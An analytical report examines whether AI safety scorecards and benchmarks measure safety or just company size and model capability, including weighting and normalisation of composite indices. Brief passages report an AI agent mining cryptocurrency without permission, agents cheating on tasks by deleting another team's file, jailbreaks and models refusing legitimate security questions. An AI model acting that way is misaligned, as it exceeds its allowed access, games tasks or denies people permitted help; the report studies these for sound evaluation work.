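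Other expensive indicators currently do little to separate companies. Human uplift trials measure whether people perform a dangerous task better with an AI model than without one. None of the nine companies ran one on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Anthropic had run trials on an earlier model, and an earlier Google model was part of a laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund. Reviewers may have given the two companies some credit for these earlier trials. All nine entries for independent review of safety evaluations read "Not Mentioned", so that indicator cannot change the ranking.

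That may change for independent review. An Illinois law will require "large frontier developers" to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Large companies will then automatically have evidence for this indicator, while smaller companies will have it only if they choose to pay for an audit.

Bug bounties reward outsiders for finding flaws, and a 200-person developer could offer rewards as large as those at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak worked on all five of its biology questions, in a two-month programme. A company pays only if someone succeeds, although it needs staff to check the submissions. The scope of the programme also matters. xAI pays up to $20,000 but excludes flaws in how its models behave, which are the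 main subject of the indicator.

External testing can also be affordable. OpenAI reported no financial ties with the American and British government institutes that tested its model. A long list of testers was also not enough to earn a good grade. Meta listed eight outside organisations and received a D+ for Risk Assessment, while Anthropic listed only the British institute and received a C+. These grades cover all six indicators in the domain, so Meta may have lost marks elsewhere.

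### Indicators that any company can meet cheaply

Publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its model, takes almost no work because the text already exists. The indicator is almost a yes-or-no item, although reviewers also look for past versions and the reasons behind the instructions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification, and xAI only some of its prompts. The other six companies publish neither, so Google DeepMind and Meta do no better on this indicator than Mistral, despite their resources. A 200-person company could match Anthropic's prompt disclosure with a few days' work, unless its prompts contained commercial secrets.

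All nine companies in the index train their models on consumers' conversations by default, although several exempt business customers. A small developer could beat all nine on this part of the user privacy indicator by not training on those conversations by default. It wouldn't need to hire anyone, but it would lose training data.

Whistleblowing policies require almost as few resources. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one, and a small company could adopt the features that reviewers praised, such as anonymous reporting channels and protection from retaliation. Guaranteeing an independent investigation would be harder at a small company, where everyone knows everyone else. But even the leading companies score at or near zero on standards for investigations, so a 200-person company would be at little disadvantage. Three of the four Governance & Accountability indicators require few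 resources to meet, so a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for the F that Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received in that category.

A company that lets anyone download its model gains credit for privacy, because customers can run the model on their own computers, but loses credit for protecting safeguards, because customers can also remove them. Neither releasing the model nor keeping it private takes many staff, but a small company may depend on free downloads to attract users, so keeping the model private could hurt it more than it would hurt Google.

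### Indicators that reward disclosure

Scores on these indicators may partly reflect how many people a company has to document its work, much as ESG scores rose with the amount of data available on a company.

How a company presents a test result can matter as much as whether it has one. Anthropic and Z.ai both reported results on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. Anthropic included its result in a safety assessment, and the Future of Life Institute listed it as evidence of testing for cybersecurity risk. Z.ai reported a score of 43.2% in a technical report, which the institute described as "not related to risk assessment". Z.ai had already run the test, but to get credit for it, the company would have needed someone to explain what the score implied about risk and how the company planned to respond.

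Companies with many earlier publications have another advantage. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro contained little about how its testers drew out the model's full abilities, but it referred readers to a longer report on the previous model, so the institute added the methods from that report to the company's entry. This was reasonable because the methods probably still applied, but a new company has no earlier reports to refer to.

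### Who answered the survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey shows how difficult it is to separate a company's size from its willingness to disclose. The institute emailed the survey to companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. Sixteen of the 35 questions were about whistleblowing policies, and the rest covered external testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. The institute divided its 2025 survey the same way, so a company that answered then could reuse much of its work. A 200-person company could probably complete the survey in a few days if it already had the policies and practices in question.

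Replying directly adds little to a company's score. If reviewers weighted the ten Information Sharing indicators equally and gave an A for a reply and an F for silence, a reply would raise the overall score by about 0.07 points (4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6). That is far less than the 0.44-point gap between Meta and Z.ai, but more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai, which replied, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

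Survey replies also provided evidence for other indicators. Google DeepMind shared an unpublished internal whistleblowing policy. OpenAI described how it can quickly withdraw a faulty model and how it tests models' effects on users' mental health.

Honest answers can also count against a company. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model, and in its findings the institute criticised the delay. Z.ai said it had commissioned no external testing before release. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which did not reply, the same entry reads "No public mention", which is less definite than Z.ai's answer.

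Company size does not explain well who replied to the survey. Z.ai replied and Alibaba did not, although Alibaba is far larger. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and it probably still has enough staff to complete it. The response rate has changed little, with five of nine companies replying in 2026 and five of eight replying to the previous edition, as Fortune (2025) reported. The survey seems to reward willingness to answer more than headcount. Companies with more good news to report may be more willing to answer, so a rater cannot assume that companies that did not reply resemble those that did.

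### Indicators that may penalise size

The indicator on safety incidents works against large companies. The evidence is a written list of publicly reported cases, with the company's response to each, and it includes no figures on how many people use the product. How many cases appear depends on three things:

expected recorded incidents = users × serious incidents per user × chance that an incident becomes public

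A clean incident record is weak evidence that a small company's product is safe. Suppose two companies each cause one serious incident a year for every 50 million users, and every incident becomes public. A company with 500 million users should expect ten incidents a year, while one with 5 million should expect 0.1. If incidents occur independently, the smaller company will have a clean record in about 90% of years. Even if its product caused five times as many incidents per user, it would have a clean record in about 61% of years.

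Incidents at larger companies are probably also more likely to become public, because journalists watch well-known companies more closely and lawyers prefer defendants who can pay. Much of Google DeepMind's entry concerns Character.AI, a separate company whose chatbot allegedly contributed to the deaths of young users. One family sued Google too, calling it a "co-creator" because it had contributed money, staff and technology. Companies can also have longer incident records because they disclose more. Anthropic itself revealed that hackers had used its model in an espionage campaign, and Alibaba's researchers reported in a paper that one of their AI agents had begun mining cryptocurrency without permission.

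A large user base does not excuse every incident. Researchers estimated that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including roughly 23,000 depicting children. The Future of Life Institute lists nothing comparable for OpenAI or Google, though both also offer image generation to very large numbers of people.

Military work is another case where a total and a share can rank companies differently. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A small company is unlikely to win such a large contract, so judging companies by contract value would penalise large ones. Judging them by share of revenue would count more against Mistral, which gets 10–15% of its revenue from defence work, than against Google, for which $200 million is a tiny fraction of revenue. The reviewers explicitly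 weighed military work only for Anthropic, so their comments do not suggest that they applied either measure consistently.

A large workforce also creates more opportunities for public disputes with employees. Reviewers cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and OpenAI's alleged firing of an employee for raising concerns. They disagreed about how to treat DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was little to evaluate, while others noted that these companies had no reported incidents. All three still received an F for Governance & Accountability, so having no reported incidents did little to make up for missing policies.

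### Why Chinese regulation can look like an effect of size

Three of the nine companies are Chinese, and none of those three scored above a D-. Their low scores could reflect both having less money than the American leaders and Chinese regulation, which affects what companies publish. Regulation is a possible confounder, meaning a factor linked to both size and score that can make the two seem more closely related than they are.

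Chinese developers must register their algorithms with the government and complete security assessments before release, so they produce some of their safety evidence for regulators instead of the public. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this may partly explain why these developers make fewer voluntary commitments. It summarizes the relevant Chinese rules in each domain for reviewers, but leaves them to decide how much credit a company deserves for following the law.

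The choice of indicators also affects scores. Three of the Information Sharing indicators cover the G7 reporting process, the EU code and the Seoul commitments. A research institute under China's industry ministry published safety commitments that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba all signed, but no Information Sharing indicator covers them. They appear only on the grading sheet for safety frameworks, where they earned a little credit, although one reviewer dismissed them as "generic".

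Chinese law can also raise a score. A national standard requires companies to label AI-generated text and images, so all three Chinese companies receive a "Yes" for watermarking. The institute found no text watermark at Anthropic or OpenAI. A 200-person Chinese developer would meet this indicator by obeying the law, though watermarking takes engineering work.

American law may make size and jurisdiction even harder to separate. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks. As these laws take effect, large American companies will have to publish frameworks, while smaller American companies and many foreign ones will not have to.

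Comparing companies within one country removes some of this problem. Alibaba is by far the largest of the three Chinese companies, yet it scored slightly lower than Z.ai, which does not suggest that size matters much among them. But three companies are too few to settle the question, and Z.ai had the advantage of answering the survey. Mistral cannot be compared this way because it is the only European company in the index.

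## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or capability?

Replacing documents with benchmarks would stop a scorecard from rewarding paperwork. But the scorecard could still favor large companies if their more capable models do well on safety benchmarks simply because they are better at answering questions.

In the AI Safety Index, a company that rose from an F to an A on all four benchmarks would gain about 0.30 points if reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally. That is slightly more than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether benchmarks measure safety or capability matters far more for scorecards that consist entirely of benchmarks.

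### How to test a benchmark for overlap with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the first broad test. Many of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and by "safetywashing" they meant passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. Their method has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They arranged the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
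2. They normalised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate.
3. They calculated the table's first principal component. This is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each model's value on it is its capability score.
4. They reversed safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then calculated the rank correlation between each one and the capability score.

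The first principal component accounted for 71% of the variation in the capability benchmarks because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. If every pair of *b* benchmarks has correlation *r*, the component's share of the variation is (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*) / *b*. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.675, which gives a share of 70% for 12 benchmarks.

They compared their results with the 0.815 correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests that measure much the same skills. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

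| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Rejecting common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Good answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Correct answers to expert science questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ (ambiguous) | -0.37 |
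| Resisting jailbreaks | Three types of attack | -0.28 to -0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | -0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | -0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | -0.81 to -0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The links with computing power, which is one meaning of size, were similar. Among the 21 models with an estimate of training compute, the correlation between compute and benchmark score was 0.83 for TruthfulQA and 0.82 for ETHICS.

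The way a benchmark is scored can create a link between safety scores and capability. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also includes a term that depends on accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, this term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

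### Capability or better safety training?

A high correlation between safety scores and capability does not prove that a benchmark measures capability. More capable models are usually newer and have often had more safety training, so even a perfect test of safety would correlate with capability.

This objection is weaker for some benchmarks than for others. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into chat assistants and so have usually missed most of their safety training. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability in those models, so differences in safety training are unlikely to explain most of the link. The objection is stronger for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, because developers train models specifically to refuse them. But in the 2024 sample, the more capable models were if anything slightly worse at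 resisting jailbreaks.

The capability score is also open to a statistical objection. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, points out that a principal component absorbs the peculiarities of individual benchmarks, such as a required answer format. A latent factor model, which assumes that a few hidden abilities produce the scores, instead puts those peculiarities in a separate error term. The problem is probably small when a score combines 12 benchmarks. It could matter more if a safety benchmark and many of the capability benchmarks were multiple-choice, since a model that handled that format badly would do poorly on both.

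An experiment could separate the effects of capability and safety training on benchmark scores. A developer would train a small and a large model, make two copies of each, and give the same safety training to one copy of each. The scores below are invented.

| | Small, no safety training | Small, safety training | Large, no safety training | Large, safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark X | 40 | 70 | 42 | 72 |
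| Benchmark Y | 40 | 43 | 70 | 73 |

Benchmark X responds to safety training and Benchmark Y to capability. But scores on both rise by more than 30 points between the first and last columns, so someone who saw only those columns could not tell which benchmark was which. Comparisons of public models often have this problem, because they compare an old, small, lightly trained model with a new, large, heavily trained one.

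Outsiders cannot run this experiment on a company's private models, but they could run a version of it on open-weight ones. An easier option is to adjust for capability statistically, much as McGillivray adjusted countries' well-being for income. The researcher uses ranks to calculate each model's residuals on two tests, then checks whether the two sets of residuals still correlate. This method needs many models, and it removes only the effect of the kind of capability the researcher has measured.

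### What newer models show

The capability component has appeared across several generations of models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) estimates that it explains 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores for recent frontier models. The link between capability and safety is much less consistent.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' behaviour and labels each as safe or unsafe. How closely R-Judge results tracked capability depended on the scoring method. The standard score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

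A more basic fault of F1 is that a program can outscore some models without distinguishing safe records from unsafe ones. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones and is right 52.7% of the time. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. A score can therefore measure safety poorly even if it does not measure capability.

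Correlations found in small samples can also disappear as more models are added. In the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between MMLU scores and correctly recognising safe records was 0.85, but it fell to 0.16 with 20 models. A rater who calculates such a correlation from the flagship models of nine companies should expect it to be similarly unstable.

Wang and colleagues also adjusted for capability, using MMLU and GPQA. After the adjustment, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, still had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the two tests measure something in common besides general knowledge, although with 19 models the uncertainty range was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result is little evidence about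 other kinds of safety.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only 0.10 between safety and capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models but also among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly capable and much safer. The study measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, as a measure of safety, classing it as an alignment benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.62 with capability.

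The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported a similar split between capability and safety among the leading models of late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on most capability benchmarks but trailed other frontier models on safety. Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind on capability and ranked first on safety.

Safety scores also have less in common with each other than capability scores do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. It estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, adjusting for how difficult the questions were and how well they separated strong models from weak ones. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%: how strictly models refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that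 depends on context.

Models that scored higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between -0.67 and -0.77). Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so averaging the two scores would hide which quality a model had.

### Why capability raises some safety scores and lowers others

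Capability raises a safety score when a model needs knowledge or reasoning to give the safe answer. A model cannot reject a misconception if it doesn't know the truth, which helps explain the TruthfulQA result. Capability lowers the score when the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge against a model. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on weapons-relevant biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it scores correct answers as unsafe. A model that guesses at random therefore looks safer than one that understands the subject, even if the second would refuse to help an attacker.

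An AgentHarm score can reflect capability as well as safety. Wang and colleagues used the official scoring, which measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent can earn a safe score either by refusing or by trying and failing. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with one of the lowest GPQA scores. Incompetence may have helped it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo scored even lower on GPQA and ranked fourth from last on AgentHarm.

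In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) removed this effect by giving the models AgentHarm's cybercrime and fraud tasks without any tools and scoring only whether they agreed to help. They use this version in a larger index. It measures willingness to do harm, while the official version measures something closer to the harm an agent would actually do. A rater could reasonably want either measure, but should not expect both to have the same relationship with capability.

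A benchmark can also reduce the influence of capability by pairing prompts. *FORTRESS* (2025) matches each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject, so a model can't do well on both halves by refusing everything or answering everything. Telling harmful prompts from harmless ones still takes some understanding, so pairing does not remove the influence of capability entirely.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

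Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a version of FORTRESS in the safety index it launched on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common ways of getting around refusals. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse and weapons, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

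None of this directly rewards general knowledge, but the testing conditions could still link the scores to capability. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services, which can include separate filters that block dangerous requests. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without such filters, because a determined attacker would do the same. This is a realistic way to estimate risk, but it credits proprietary models with protection that open-weight models are tested without.

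Open-weight models are also less capable on average. In the October edition of its separate Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best proprietary model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. The company plots safety against intelligence, but an upward trend across all the models could come from the filters alone. Checking for a trend among only the open-weight models would be a fairer test.

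### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The same problem affects the finding that open-weight models fare worst, which Whitehead reported on 2 December 2026. The tracker behind that report is almost certainly Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company had launched the day before. It publishes results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and it keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

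One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space and did so by deleting a file another team was using. The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

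Capability could affect these results in either direction. A stronger agent is more likely to notice a way to cheat, but also more likely to be able to finish the task honestly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models had low cheating rates, so high capability does not have to mean more cheating. The results do not show whether capability, safety training or both kept those rates low.

The effect of openness is just as hard to isolate. Open-weight models tend to be less capable than closed ones and to come from different companies, and they may run without outside filters. To find the effect of releasing a model's weights, a researcher would have to compare open and closed models that were similar in all these respects.

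### EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index, which the research group EuroSafeAI published in September 2026, uses the modified AgentHarm tasks. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the four risks that the EU's code of practice for AI developers prioritises: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

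The researchers rewrote each item in several ways and placed it in a realistic work setting, in case models had memorised the originals. The average score uses all these versions. The worst-case score takes a model's lowest result on each item and averages these across items. A model's worst-case score can't be higher than its average score, and the gap ranged from 14.8 points (Claude Sonnet 5) to 36.6 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

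The size of the fall shows how much a model's behaviour depends on the wording. Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 31B had almost identical averages, at 72.4 and 72.3, but in the worst case Llama scored 35.8 and Gemma 50.3. Some of the fall may come from the rewriting, since a reviewer judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the same harm.

The published scores also allow a rough check on capability. The table compares models from the same company, listing the one that is probably less capable first.

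| Company | Models | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Sonnet 5 | 89.9 → 87.9 | 73.2 → 73.1 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 → Grok 4.5 | 81.3 → 77.4 | 61.9 → 59.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5 → GLM 5.2 | 82.9 → 79.7 | 61.4 → 58.0 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash → V4 Pro | 64.3 → 60.3 | 33.8 → 30.8 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Maverick | 72.4 → 60.7 | 35.8 → 32.6 |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B → Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.3 → 73.7 | 50.3 → 53.3 |
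| Mistral | Small 4 → Medium 3.5 | 44.8 → 48.0 | 16.2 → 20.5 |

In five of the seven pairs, the less capable model scored higher on both measures. Most of these differences are small, but there is no sign that greater capability raises the score within a company. The differences between companies are much larger. Both Anthropic models average above 87, while both Mistral models average below 49. How a company trains its models seems to affect these scores more than how capable the models are.

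The companies' scores may differ partly because some models refuse more requests than others. The index tests whether models answer legitimate security questions, but the result does not count towards the grade. Mistral scored 98.8 on this test and Anthropic 54.6. Across the nine companies, the rank correlation between this test and the overall worst-case score is -0.95, so the safer a company's models look, the more legitimate security questions they tend to refuse. A model that refused every security question would score very well on cyberattacks, and its grade would not fall for failing to help the people who defend against them.

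Emmerson and colleagues also let users decide how much capability should count against a model, by moving a slider that sets *w* in this formula:

score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here *s* is the safety score and *c* is the model's capability on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. When *w* is 0, only safety counts, and when *w* is 1, only lack of capability counts. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, while model B has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20.

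| Capability weight (w) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.25 | 67.3 | 64.5 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 69.3 |
| 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 |

The order reverses when *w* passes about 0.29. Letting capability lower the score is reasonable because a capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail. But the formula also lowers the score of a model whose safeguards never fail. A model with a safety score of 100 and a capability score of 60 gets only 63.2 when *w* is 0.5. Multiplying the failure rate by capability would fit this reasoning better, because a model that never failed would then count as having no risk, however capable it was.

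The capability scale is also somewhat arbitrary. A score of 100 on the Intelligence Index is not a natural limit, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions. Emmerson and colleagues used version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis replaced in October with a version that has new benchmarks and different weights. Switching to it could change a model's risk score even if the model stayed the same.

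*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission, proposes using capability and safety benchmarks as two triggers for identifying risky models. A scorecard could similarly publish capability and safety results side by side. A single score can make a weak model with poor safeguards look the same as a powerful model with good ones, and separate results would let readers tell them apart.

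## How do normalisation, weights and aggregation let one factor dominate a score?

An indicator's weight determines how many points a company would gain by improving on it. The indicator's effect on the differences between companies' scores also depends on how widely their marks vary and whether those marks rise and fall with marks on other indicators. Size can therefore explain most of the differences between scores even if no single indicator linked to size has a large weight.

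### Weight and influence

One measure of an indicator's influence is its share of the composite score's variance, which is the average squared distance of companies' scores from their mean:

share of indicator i = wᵢ × Cov(xᵢ, y) / Var(y)

Here wᵢ and xᵢ are the indicator's weight and normalised value, and y is the composite score. The covariance, Cov, is the correlation between xᵢ and y multiplied by both standard deviations (the square roots of their variances). An indicator's share therefore grows with its weight, its spread and its correlation with the composite score. The shares of all indicators add up to 100%.

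The AI Safety Index gives each of its six domains a weight of 16.7%. Judging by the nine companies' letter grades, however, Governance & Accountability accounts for 20% of the variance in the overall score and Existential Safety for only 11%, because Existential Safety grades differ little between companies, running from F to D+. These shares measure only differences between companies. The low Existential Safety grades still pull down every company's score, which matters to anyone who reads the overall grade as an absolute mark.

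A share can be negative if an indicator moves against the others, which makes it awkward to interpret. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, preferred a measure that cannot fall below zero, the correlation ratio:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

The term E[y | xᵢ] is the average composite score among companies with the same value on the indicator. The ratio is 1 if those averages vary as much as the scores, which means the indicator fully determines the score, and 0 if the averages are all the same. When the relationship between the indicator and the score is linear, the ratio equals their squared correlation. The ratios for different indicators can add up to more than 1, because when two indicators are correlated, the variation they share is counted in both ratios.

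### Three indicators with equal weight

Suppose a scorecard has three indicators: the number of safety papers a company publishes (A), the length of its safety documentation (B) and the quality of its whistleblowing policy (C). The rater standardises all three to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and weights them equally. A and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with headcount. Their correlation with each other is 0.81, which is what headcount alone would produce (0.9 × 0.9). C is unrelated to headcount and to the other two indicators.

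The correlation between the composite score and headcount follows in three steps. Adding the indicators instead of averaging them makes no difference to it.

1. The variance of A + B + C is 1 + 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.81) = 4.62.
2. The covariance of the sum with standardised headcount is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8.
3. The correlation is 1.8 / √4.62 = 0.84.

Headcount can therefore predict 70% of the variation in the score, even though a third of the score's weight is on something unrelated to headcount. A and B each account for 39% of the variance (1.81 / 4.62), and C for 22% (1 / 4.62).

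The rater can weaken C further without changing its weight. If reviewers avoid extreme marks on whistleblowing policies and this halves C's standard deviation, its variance falls from 1 to 0.25. The correlation with headcount then rises to 1.8 / √3.87 = 0.91, and C's share of the variance drops to 6%, although its published weight is still one third.

Reducing the correlation with headcount to 0.5 requires a much larger change in weights than most raters would consider. With weights a, a and c, the correlation is 0.5 when 1.8a / √(3.62a² + c²) = 0.5, which gives c = 3.06a. The rater would have to give C 60% of the weight, or 75% if its spread had been halved.

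### Weight and influence in real indices

Paruolo and colleagues compared weights with correlation ratios in six published indices. One was the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, for which they had data on about 400 institutions.

| Indicator | Weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 0.38 |
| Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 0.21 |
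| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 |
| Share of staff from overseas | 5% | 0.12 |
| Share of students from overseas | 5% | 0.16 |

The ratio of teachers to students, the ranking's main measure of teaching, had twice the weight of employers' opinions but less than half their influence. Employers' opinions correlated with academics' opinions, the most heavily weighted indicator, probably because both groups admire many of the same universities.

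In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and life expectancy 33%, yet their correlation ratios were 0.81 and 0.80. Paruolo and colleagues called the weights "little more than cosmetic" because the index's four indicators were so closely correlated. Negative correlations can give equally weighted indicators unequal influence. In a sustainability index, two equally weighted groups of indicators had correlation ratios of 0.64 and 0.06, because some groups improved as others got worse.

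Olczyk, Kuc-Czarnecka and Saltelli (2022), in *Changes in the Global Competitiveness Index 4.0 Methodology*, separated each component's own influence on the World Economic Forum's index from the influence it owes to its correlation with other components. Of the four main components, only human capital had appreciable influence of its own, at 0.10 out of a total of 0.88. Olczyk and colleagues could remove about a third of the 103 variables, reset the weights and still get a similar ranking.

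As with the Human Development Index, a stable ranking may only mean that the indicators share a common cause. An indicator that barely affects the ranking may still be useful. For example, a company might have published its whistleblowing policy only because a rater asked about it.

### Choosing weights to give the intended influence

A rater can also start from the influence each indicator should have and work back to the weights. Paruolo and colleagues solved this problem for straight-line relationships. Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, give a formula that amounts to the same solution when the indicators are standardised:

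weights ∝ R⁻¹v

R is the matrix of correlations between the indicators, R⁻¹ is its inverse, and v lists the relative correlations the rater wants the indicators to have with the score. Shared variance is the square of the correlation, so a rater who wants one indicator to share four times as much variance with the score as another would enter 2 and 1 in v.

For equal influence in the invented scorecard, v is 1, 1, 1. The formula gives weights of 1 / 1.81 = 0.55 for A and B and 1 for C, or 26%, 26% and 48% after scaling. Each indicator then has a correlation of 0.69 with the score, but so does headcount. Equalising influence corrects for double counting but not for the choice of indicators, and A and B still largely measure headcount.

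The method can also require weights that no rater could defend. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) extended it to curved relationships, using a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the correlation ratios are as close as possible to the intended ones. This worked well for an index of how much water landscapes retain, because its indicators were only weakly correlated. The slope indicator had accounted for 31% of the total influence instead of the intended 20%, and halving its weight while adjusting the others corrected this.

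Adjusting weights to give each component its intended influence worked badly for the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The index's developers gave reporting practices 40% of the weight, but that component had only 30% of the influence. To reach 40%, it would have needed a weight of 130%, and the component for safeguards and quality controls would have needed -46%, so a country would have lost points for improving its safeguards. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, almost all the weight went to reporting practices, and South Africa fell 31 places. They recommend using such weights to diagnose an index, alongside other considerations, and not applying them blindly. Paruolo and colleagues had a similar problem with four of the five indices they tried to reweight.

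### How normalisation changes the spread

Each normalisation method gives an indicator a different spread, and so a different influence on the score. The table shows four companies that published 5, 10, 20 and 200 safety papers.

| Papers | Min-max | z-score | Rank | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | -0.66 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.03 | -0.60 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.08 | -0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
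| 200 | 1.00 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Min-max normalisation subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. The company with 200 papers pushes the other three into the bottom 8% of the scale, so the indicator does little except identify that company. A z-score subtracts the mean (58.75 papers) and divides by the standard deviation (81.7). This gives every indicator the same variance, but the company with 200 papers still scores far above the rest. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for building indices, warns that extreme values have a greater effect on a score built from z-scores. It notes that a rater can correct this when combining the indicators, for example by leaving out the best and worst indicator scores.

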